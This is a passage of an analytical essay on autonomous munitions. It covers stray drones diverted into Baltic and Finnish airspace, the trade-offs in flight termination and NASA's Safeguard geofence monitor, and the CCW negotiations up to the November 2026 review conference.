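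Further cases followed in the spring. Finnish border guards found a drone on the ice of Lake Pyhäjärvi on 1 April, and on 7 May two drones entered Latvia, where one struck an empty oil tank in Rēzekne, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). Latvia's defence minister resigned over the incursions. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said an investigation had proved that Russian electronic warfare deliberately diverted the drones, though Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia. Sybiha said he had discussed the findings with his Latvian counterpart.

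It is uncertain whether Russia steers drones into neighbouring countries or merely disrupts navigation around its ports. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia’s propaganda* (2026), an adviser at Estonia's defence ministry said in April only that the drones had "either strayed off course or were diverted". TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia* reported that, after an earlier crash, an Estonian military intelligence officer said Russia was jamming to protect strategic sites and was not aiming at Estonia. That seems the simpler explanation, since jamming that protects a port near the border will disrupt nearby drones anyway. Deliberate diversion would be more worrying for engagement areas, because an enemy who can choose where a munition goes can send it where it would do the most harm.

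DW (2026) reported that a NATO F-16 shot down one of the drones over Estonia. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported in *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace* (2026) that a French jet shot down another over Latvia on 8 June, and that Latvian authorities said Russian electronic warfare had brought it there.

The cases continued into the autumn. On 18 October people in Liepna parish in eastern Latvia reported a sound like an explosion. Daily Baltic's *Authorities find foreign drone wreckage in Alūksne forest* (2026) reports that the armed forces and police searched for two days and then stopped, and that the wreckage was not found until 24 October. On 1 November a drone that was probably Russian entered Latvia and flew back to Russia. Another, probably Ukrainian, crashed in Latvia the next day, and the military had not found it when EconoTimes' *Latvia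 Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026) appeared on 3 November.

Ukraine has launched hundreds of drones towards north-western Russia, and relatively few have strayed, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The Slovenian outlet 24ur's *Nato v latvijskem zračnem prostoru sestrelil dron* adds that those in Latvia have done minimal damage. But the count includes only drones that crossed a border and were noticed. On the day of the earlier Estonian crash, another drone came down on the Russian side of Lake Peipus, according to The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War*. Many more could have lost their way and crashed inside Russia or at sea.

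### What a lost munition can do

At least two of the drones that strayed in March still carried live explosives when they came down. A munition that has lost its position has four main options:

| Response | Main danger | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Attack outside the engagement area | Size of the position error and what lies beyond the boundary |
| Go to a safe area | Arrival at the wrong place, possibly still armed | Position, which is what the munition has lost |
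| Disarm and fall | Impact of the body, and explosive left on the ground | The disarming mechanism and later clearance |
| Explode in the air | Fragments falling on people below | Height and the number of people outdoors |

It is reasonable for a munition to continue while its navigation error is small compared with the area. Once the error leaves no usable area, continuing means attacking without an area limit, which the American directive does not allow without new operator input.

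Returning to a safe area suits a munition whose navigation is getting worse but still roughly works. The safe area has to be larger than the navigation error, so a field 400 metres across is little use to a munition whose estimated position may be wrong by a kilometre.

Whether it is better to disarm a munition or explode it depends on who is below. Suppose, using invented figures, that an explosion at low height would hit everyone outdoors within 30 metres, while a falling munition would hit anyone in a patch of 10 square metres. Suppose also that disarming fails once in 20 times, in which case the munition explodes on impact with the same effect, and that one in 100 munitions left on the ground later injures someone.

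| Response | Expected injuries in a town (200 people outdoors per km²) | Expected injuries over farmland (1 per km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Explode in the air | 0.57 | 0.003 |
| Disarm and fall | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Disarming is about 14 times safer than exploding over the town, but exploding is safer over the farmland, because hardly anyone is outdoors and the explosion leaves less for a farmer to find. A lost munition cannot determine which kind of ground it is over, so planners have to choose its response before launch. Disarming looks better if the route passes near towns. Planners can also vary the response with time, though this assumes the munition is still roughly on schedule.

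Height also affects the danger, because air slows fragments. But The War Zone reported that Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the drones in these incidents fly very low to avoid Russian detection. An explosion "in the air" could therefore be almost as dangerous as one on the ground.

Pevkur also urged Ukraine to destroy drones by remote command if they headed towards EU territory, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. That would work only if someone knew where the drone was and could still reach it by radio. Over Krāslava, Latvian radar detected the drone only about ten minutes before impact. In October the Latvian military did not have enough information even to confirm a threat. Someone would also have to decide whether the ground below was empty enough to bring the drone down there.

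### Destruction at the wrong time

A self-destruct mechanism can also fire when nothing is wrong. In March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone worth $45 million, rolled onto its back and dived into the desert during a test flight in California. Its flight termination system had worked as intended, but in response to a command meant for something else. The drone had shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a spiral, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*.

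The manufacturer told Norris, a FlightGlobal reporter, that a team more than 250 km away had been testing its own termination signal and that the Global Hawk was flying high enough to receive it. According to FlightGlobal (2000), the Air Force investigation found that the military coordinated frequencies only within a single training area and that the two ranges were in different areas. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) records that the drone received both the "arm" and the "destruct" command. Requiring two commands in sequence protects against a burst of noise, but not against another team that sends the correct sequence.

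Designers face a trade-off between a system that fires too readily and one that may not fire at all. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 1% of real emergencies and give a false alarm on 1% of normal flights.

| Rule | Misses a real emergency | Destroys a healthy munition |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector can fire the charge | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both detectors must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |

If one flight in 100 is a real emergency, the first rule destroys about two healthy munitions for every lost one. The second destroys about one healthy munition for every 100 lost ones, but it lets one in 50 lost munitions fly on. Neither rule would have helped the Global Hawk if both detectors had received the same stray signal.

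Making a munition destroy itself whenever its computer places it outside the engagement area creates another danger. An enemy who can falsify its position can trigger the self-destruction, perhaps above the town the munition was meant to avoid. Blocking attacks is a safer first response to a doubtful position, because a false alarm then causes only a missed attack, and the munition can resume if its position becomes reliable again. Self-destruction is irreversible, so it should require stronger evidence.

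### Flight termination on test ranges

American test ranges have long experience stopping vehicles that leave their assigned area. Their shared rules are in the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), or Standard 319, which applies when a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a flight termination system. The system must stop the vehicle's propulsion, keep debris out of protected areas and make the termination irrevocable. For aircraft, the standard suggests that moving the control surfaces to end controlled flight may be better than using explosives.

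The vehicle must also be unable to glide, so cutting the engine is not enough for most winged munitions. From a height of 300 metres, a munition that glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends would travel 3 km, far enough to leave the 2 km circle even from its centre.

The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95% confidence. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take almost 3,000 trials without a failure, but the Range Commanders Council considers the requirement met if the system complies with the rest of the standard, which covers design, component tests and checks before flight. The figure therefore rests mainly on engineering practice. It is still better supported than most such figures, because the standard addresses the shared causes of failure that made the mines' self-destruct figures so unreliable. Each redundant half of the system needs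 its own power source and cables, and designers must mount the halves as far apart as possible. Components must survive vibration and shock well beyond what they are likely to encounter in flight.

If a vehicle has a *fail-safe*, low voltage or a missing radio signal starts a timer, and the system terminates the flight if the fault lasts too long. Engineers can connect two fail-safes so that neither acts until both detect a fault (the second rule in the table above). The standard lets a project accept the risk of losing a healthy vehicle to a fail-safe, provided it has analysed the danger to people on the ground. The 0.999 figure covers only whether the system works when it should, and the standard sets no matching figure for how rarely it may fire by mistake.

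An *autonomous flight termination system* stores the boundary on board and decides there whether to end the flight, so it resembles a munition that enforces its own engagement area. The standard requires at least two adequate and independent sources of position, with no gap longer than three seconds. In three seconds, a munition flying at 200 km/h covers 167 metres and a missile at 900 km/h covers 750 metres. The standard also rules out tracking systems in which a single failure could produce false position data without anyone noticing.

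Jamming would make these rules hard for a munition to meet. If it carries only a satellite receiver and an inertial unit, losing the satellite signal leaves it with no independent source to check the inertial estimate against. Such a munition no longer has an adequate position three seconds after jamming begins, by the standard that American ranges apply to protect their neighbours. The standard does not apply in war, where an army may reasonably accept more risk, but the comparison shows how much jamming weakens the protection.

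Standard 319 also affects how the United States tests autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests, and a range can more safely test a munition with lost or false satellite signals if a separate system will end the flight when the munition's own boundary check fails. But testers then have to record the failed check as a failure of the munition. Even if nothing left the range, the test does not show that the weapon would keep to its engagement area without the range's equipment.

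### NASA's independent monitor

In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*). Civilian drones have the same problem. Most commercial drones have a geofence, but it usually runs on the same computer as the autopilot and uses the same sensors, so one fault can disable both.

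Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, a 2017 paper from NASA, describe a separate device that watches the boundary independently of the autopilot. Engineers call this a *run-time monitor*, because it checks the vehicle's behaviour during flight instead of trying to prove beforehand that the autopilot will never make a mistake. The monitor can be simple enough to verify thoroughly even if the autopilot is not. Safeguard works in four steps:

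1. Before flight, the operator loads the permitted area, any forbidden zones inside it and data on how the drone moves.
2. In flight, Safeguard keeps calculating the greatest distance $\varepsilon$ that the drone could travel after a termination.
3. At a distance of $\rho\varepsilon$ from the true boundary, where $\rho$ is greater than 1, it sends a warning, so that the autopilot can turn away.
4. At a distance of $\varepsilon$ it sends a termination signal through a separate connection, which can cut the motors or open a parachute.

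Ignoring air resistance, a drone that falls from 30 metres at a forward speed of 8 m/s lands after about 2.5 seconds, about 20 metres further on. A munition that falls from 300 metres at 50 m/s travels about 390 metres. Added to the 500-metre position error in the earlier example, this means the munition would have to terminate once its estimated position was 1.1 km from the centre. Even if its boundary software worked perfectly, it could use only about 3.9 of the original 12.6 square kilometres.

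NASA flew Safeguard on an octocopter at its Langley research centre. In one series of flights, the octocopter repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangle while Safeguard recorded its signals without acting on them. Young and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed detections, but they do not give the number of crossings, so no failure rate can be calculated.

In another test, the octocopter flew along a road at 8 m/s towards a forbidden zone over an intersection. Safeguard's warning made it back away three times. The team then simulated an autopilot that ignored all commands, including the warning. Safeguard sent the termination signal, and the drone landed before it reached the zone. The team used an automatic landing to avoid damaging the aircraft, so this flight did not test whether the drone would have stayed out of the zone with its motors stopped. The allowance for wind also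 needed more work.

Ancel (2024) describes later NASA flights in which small drones estimated their risk during flight and carried out emergency manoeuvres, either automatically or through a pilot. The monitoring was independent of the autopilot. NASA describes a similar range of responses for Safeguard, from finding another route to an emergency landing, with cutting the power as a last resort.

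A munition could use such a monitor to enforce its area and time window. Enforcing the target class is harder, because the monitor would need a second classifier, which might share the first one's errors.

### What a proof covers

Safeguard's designers did more than test the part of the software that decides whether a point lies inside a boundary. One method this part uses is *ray casting*, in which the computer draws a line from the point in one direction and counts how often the line crosses the edge of the area. An odd number of crossings means the point is inside. The method can go wrong in some cases, such as when the line passes exactly through a corner.

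NASA's engineers wrote exact mathematical specifications for the main functions and proved many of the smaller functions inside them correct, including the one that checks whether the line crosses an edge. Dill and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs assume exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds them, and that a complete proof of the ray-casting method would be very difficult. The team therefore also compared the program with the specification on 500 shapes, using 200 points for each. Where the two disagreed about a point, the test checked that the point lay very close to an edge.

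That is strong evidence for the logic, and 100,000 test points are far more than any programme of test flights could provide. But rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the half-kilometre error in the invented example. Let $p$ be the munition's true position, $\hat{p}$ its estimated position and $A_e$ the part of the engagement area at least $e$ from the edge. The claim that matters to people outside the area is

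$$\hat{p} \in A_e \ \text{ and } \ |p - \hat{p}| \le e \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \in A$$

A proof can establish that this reasoning is valid and that the program checks the first condition correctly, but not that the second condition holds, because whether the position error is no larger than $e$ depends on the sensors, the weather and what the enemy transmits. For example, a navigation unit on a Global Hawk developed a fault in California in 2017, and the aircraft exceeded the speed its structure could withstand and broke up, according to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released*.

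The stored boundary also needs separate checks. Safeguard's designers handle boundary data under the standards that airlines use for navigation databases, which include checks on accuracy, age and whether anyone has altered the data. They also added a second positioning system that uses radio transmitters on the ground. NASA can install these along the roads of its own campus, but an army cannot count on having them in the area it is about to attack.

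## 2014 to 2026: limits in international negotiations

Even if a munition keeps to its limits exactly, they protect civilians only if the army chose sensible ones, and no treaty on autonomous weapons specifies what those limits should be. States have been discussing such a treaty in Geneva since 2014. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a formal expert group took over in 2017. The group works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a text.

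### How the limits entered the talks

The group's early sessions dealt with how humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to autonomous weapons. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States helped to draft them and has cited them ever since. The principles confirm that the law applies in full and that people cannot hand their responsibility for complying with it to machines. They give little guidance on what a commander should do before launching a weapon.

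The joint study by SIPRI (2020) and the ICRC, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, addressed the more practical question of what type and degree of human control armies need. It concluded in part that people can exercise some control before launch by restricting the target type, the area and the duration. Article 36 (2024), a British organization that campaigns on weapons, points out that sensors determine the object, time and place of each attack after the last human decision. The limits give the commander approximate control over all three.

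In 2021, the ICRC proposed binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the duration, area and scale of use, and would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature. That would include a tank but exclude a bridge or a house, which becomes a lawful target only because of its location or its actual or intended military use. The ICRC also suggested using these weapons only where there are no civilians, with people supervising them and able to switch them off in time.

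States did not take up the proposal that year. The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, failed to agree on negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that 40 countries had called for new law, and mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for the failure. The United States suggested spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, which received little support. The conference settled on ten more days of discussion in 2022.

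In 2023 the United States and several allies submitted draft articles that presented limits on autonomous weapons as ways to comply with existing humanitarian law. The expert group's report that year said states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. States that disagreed about a treaty could therefore agree on which limits to list, but not on whether a state must set them. The phrase "when necessary" left that decision to each state.

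Late in 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore write rules without deciding whether they would be legally binding. It met formally for 30 days over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft during the second session of 2024 and revised it repeatedly until September 2026.

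### The draft of December 2025

By 18 December 2025 the expert group, officially the CCW GGE on LAWS (for "lethal autonomous weapon systems"), had provisionally agreed on a text that covers all four limits and the end of the mission. The choice of words leaves states a lot of room:

| Subject | Wording | What a state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| All the control measures | States "should" take them, "inter alia" | Leave one out, or rely on others |
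| The four limits | "limiting or otherwise restricting" the scale of the operation | Choose any area, duration, target type and number of attacks |
| Changes in flight | The system cannot "significantly" modify mission parameters without human intervention | Let the munition make changes that the state considers minor |
| End of the mission | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Provide only one of the two |
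| Place and target | "a defined perimeter" and "military objects" | Draw a perimeter of any size |
| Design and development | The measures "must be taken into account" | Consider them and decide against them |

The strongest wording on limits, in a separate clause, prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by" humanitarian law. A state that let a munition search for trucks over a city for nine hours might well break that rule, even though the clause on duration is only a recommendation. But proving a breach would require showing that existing law demanded a shorter time or a smaller area, so the prohibition depends on the general law that the limits were supposed to make more specific.

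The draft's "and/or" allows three designs. A munition can have a radio link through which an operator can deactivate it, a built-in mechanism that works without a link, or both. Suppose, using invented figures, that an enemy jams the link on 30% of flights and the mechanism fails 5% of the time. With only a link, nobody can control 30% of munitions. With only a mechanism, 5% remain live after their deadline, and nobody can stop any munition before its deadline. With both, 1.5% remain live after their deadline with nobody able to stop them, provided the failures are independent. *Amended Protocol II* is stricter with scattered anti-personnel mines, which must have both self-destruction and a backup and must meet set failure rates. The draft sets no failure rate or deadline. A munition whose fuze stops working when its battery runs down could already count as having a self-deactivation mechanism.

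The perimeter clause is broader than an engagement area because it limits the weapon's "operation", which could include the flight to the target as well as the attack. A state that launches munitions from 40 km away would then need a perimeter that includes the whole route. The clause is also weaker, because a state that drew only that one boundary could comply while letting the munition attack anywhere along the route.

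"Military objects" is also ambiguous, because the usual legal term is "military objective". Read literally, the clause rules out targeting people, even soldiers, because people are not objects. But it omits the ICRC's words "by nature", so a pickup truck that fighters are using could count as a military object, although most pickups are civilian and a sensor may not be able to tell the difference.

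### What survived in September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 1 September the draft still contained the limits, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The draft's paragraph on human judgement and control listed restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. It also allowed only humans to change the target and mission parameters, and required that people be able to deactivate or neutralize the system.

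At the next day's session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), delegates argued largely over single words, and the chair called verbs "something of a headache". Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not" in a rule against attacking civilians. The United States opposed the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot "anticipate" and "limit". It could accept both concepts, but argued that existing prohibitions already applied.

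On 3 September he deleted a paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. The Philippines, Cuba, New Zealand and Chile were among those that regretted or worried about the deletion, according to that afternoon's transcript.

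The clause on the four limits probably remained in the text. When the chair presented his redraft, he described one of the control measures as essentially the language of the 2023 report with clarifications, and that report had listed target types, duration and scope. He had also split one measure into two. In December the limits had been item B and changes to mission parameters item C, so splitting item A would have moved them to C and D. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye referred to item D as the one on mission parameters, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. This is consistent with the limits clause still being on the list.

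Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), published after the adoption, doesn't mention the limits among the things that states removed. But neither it nor the debates give the adopted wording on limits, so they don't show whether the perimeter or the "and/or" on self-destruction remained.

Human Rights Watch says the adopted report also dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organization says Russia, the United States and others insisted on the changes that weakened the text. The loss of the reference to design matters for the limits because a commander can set a boundary or a self-destruct time only if the maker has built in the means to do so.

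Pakistan had argued for keeping predictability, saying that people cannot judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful unless they can anticipate what the weapon will do. A commander who knows the engagement area knows where the effects will occur, but not how often the munition will attack the wrong object there. According to the chair, the adopted text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, which partly overlaps with predictability.

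Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. Austria still called the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiations.

The final text has a fairly strong definition, which the chair put on record as covering any system *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, whatever its intended use. A system counts as autonomous unless personnel choose a "specific group" of targets, such as one particular formation, rather than only a category. The American directive draws a similar line, and both leave a difficulty when a formation scatters before the munitions arrive.

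Türkiye joined the consensus but did not accept that "must" created new obligations. It understood the clause on mission parameters to allow any autonomous function within parameters that a human had authorized beforehand. On that reading, once a commander has approved an area, a time window and a target class, the munition may do everything else by itself.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

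Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. A month before the session, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 supporting parties. The UN General Assembly had also asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying a Reuters report.

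The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The change of verb lets opponents argue in 2028 that they never agreed to make a treaty. But the group now has a mandate to produce an instrument, rather than only elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that binding rules were still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, and pointed to a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, which 163 states had backed in a General Assembly committee in October. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

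### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide its form. It expects autonomous weapons to have advantages under humanitarian law. The United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute. Türkiye does not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument.

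These states have a reasonable point about the limits, because existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires commanders to take feasible precautions. If a search of a crowded district would probably kill civilians out of proportion to its military value, it is unlawful whether or not a treaty limits its duration. A binding rule that required states to limit the duration but set no maximum would add little.

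Supporters of a treaty answer that a general duty lets every state judge its own limits. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the UN human rights office's view that armed groups and criminals may find autonomous weapons that target people easier to obtain unless states prohibit them. This is an argument for controlling production and transfer, which the paragraph that the chair deleted had addressed.

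The ICRC's proposed restrictions on targets would change the law much more than a clause on duration would. A munition that recognizes soldiers and attacks them in a trench, with no civilians for miles, can be lawful today but would be illegal under the ICRC's proposal. The proposal would also have ruled out the attack in Zaporizhzhia, if the investigators are right that the drone was looking for fuel tanks, because a fuel tank at a petrol station is not military by nature.

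None of this would bind a state that did not join the treaty. Supporters could negotiate a new treaty outside the CCW without the states that object, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended this route in 2021. The rules would probably be stronger, but Russia, the United States and Israel would be unlikely to join. The CCW works by consensus, which keeps those countries in the negotiations but gives each of them a veto.

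### A judgement that expires

The legal case for limits assumes that a commander can look at an area, judge that an attack there would be lawful, and rely on that judgement until the time window closes. But people move in and out of the area after its boundary is fixed at launch. The attack may therefore become unlawful, or at least one the commander would never have approved, even if the munition stays within its limits.

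Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, breaks this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and singling out the actual person or object. Before launching a munition to find a radar in a valley, staff can gather information and decide that radars of this type are military, but they can't single out the particular radar because nobody knows yet which one the munition will find. Sari concludes that the duty continues after launch until someone or something has identified the specific target.

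According to Sari, the ICRC takes a different view and suggests that the operator has to complete the verification before launch. Either position supports a short time window. If people must finish the assessment before launch, the munition should not search for longer than the assessment is likely to stay true. If the duty to verify continues in flight, an operator has to keep watching, or the munition has to do part of the verification itself. Sari points out that how long a prior assessment stays valid is an open legal question.

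Operators weigh civilian harm against military advantage after verifying the target. In Sari's view, they can't fully do this at launch if they have not yet verified the target. Attacking a radar beside a clinic would be expected to harm far more civilians than attacking the same radar in an empty field.

States that consider existing law sufficient can fairly reply that every attack relies on an earlier judgement. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell in flight if a car turns onto the road. The law requires feasible precautions and has never required certainty. The difference is mostly one of time, but it is large, because a shell is in the air for about a minute and a Harpy can search for nine hours.

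A simple model gives an idea of how fast a judgement goes out of date. Suppose reconnaissance finds no civilians in the engagement area, and that groups of civilians then enter at random at an average rate of $\mu$ per hour. If the picture is $a$ hours old when the window opens and the window lasts $w$ hours, the chance that somebody has entered before it closes is

$$1 - e^{-\mu(a+w)}$$

With an invented rate of one group every four hours, the results are:

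| Age of the picture when the window opens | Time window | Chance that civilians have entered by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 25% |
| 30 minutes | 9 hours | 91% |

A commander who will accept a chance of at most $q$ can turn the formula round to find the longest window:

$$w \le \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{\mu} - a$$

For $q$ = 10%, the window must close within about 25 minutes of the reconnaissance. If the reconnaissance is already half an hour old, no window is short enough. The December 2025 draft would let a state limit the duration without considering how old its information was.

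Shrinking the area reduces this danger less than it reduces the danger from classifier errors. People enter across the edge, so the rate of entry depends roughly on the edge's length. Halving both sides of a rectangle removes three quarters of the area but only half of the edge, so $\mu$ falls by about half. The total allowance doubles to about 50 minutes, which leaves a window of about 20 minutes if the picture is again half an hour old. The model overstates the danger in one respect, since civilians who enter a large area may never come near the target.

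On 2 September the expert group's chair reported divergent views on whether the rule against attacking civilians should include extra precautions for changes in the status of protected people and objects. A time window on its own is not such a precaution, because it ends at a set time regardless of any such change.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gave delegates some practice with such problems. It prepared a field manual with scenarios for autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, and ran four workshops during the September session, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The scenarios cover wars between states and civil wars, and each comes with legal questions. The three invented cases below, one each for air, land and sea, show how differently a judgement can hold up over time.

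In a war between two states, a navy lays a munition that for three days attacks only submerged vessels in open water. The navy's judgement that it will not hit civilians should remain valid throughout because the munition, like CAPTOR, does not attack surface vessels. The navy could still have reason to reverse its decision to attack if a neutral submarine entered the area or the two states agreed to a ceasefire on the second day. If the munition has no communications link, the navy cannot stop it in either case.

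An air force might send a munition to hunt mobile radars for six hours over a district with two villages. A radar is military by nature, so its legal status will hardly change, but after four hours its crew could park it in a village square. The ICRC's restriction on targets prevents errors caused by a change in status, but not those caused by a change in surroundings. A limit on area helps more here than a limit on time, because planners could draw the boundary to exclude both villages.

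In a civil war, a government might use autonomous munitions against armed pickup trucks on a country road. Reconnaissance at dawn shows only fighters, so the commander allows the munitions to attack for four hours. At nine, people drive to market in similar pickups. The commander's judgement was sound at dawn, but anyone who knew the area could have predicted when it would stop being valid. Ending the window at half past eight would have prevented this danger without a better sensor. It would not have helped if families had fled nearby fighting along the road at seven.

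An operator with a working link could keep the judgement up to date. For example, the munition could have permission to attack for only ten minutes at a time, and the operator could renew the permission after looking at live video. If the enemy jammed the link, the permission would lapse and the munition would stop attacking, much as the American directive requires when a weapon can't get the operator input it needs.

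The December draft would allow this arrangement but not require it. Many armies would resist making it compulsory, because an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the link, and they want autonomous munitions largely because these keep working without one. Constant renewal would be difficult for the munition at sea and would protect few civilians there. It could save lives on the market road, so a treaty could reasonably require it only for targets that look like civilian objects.
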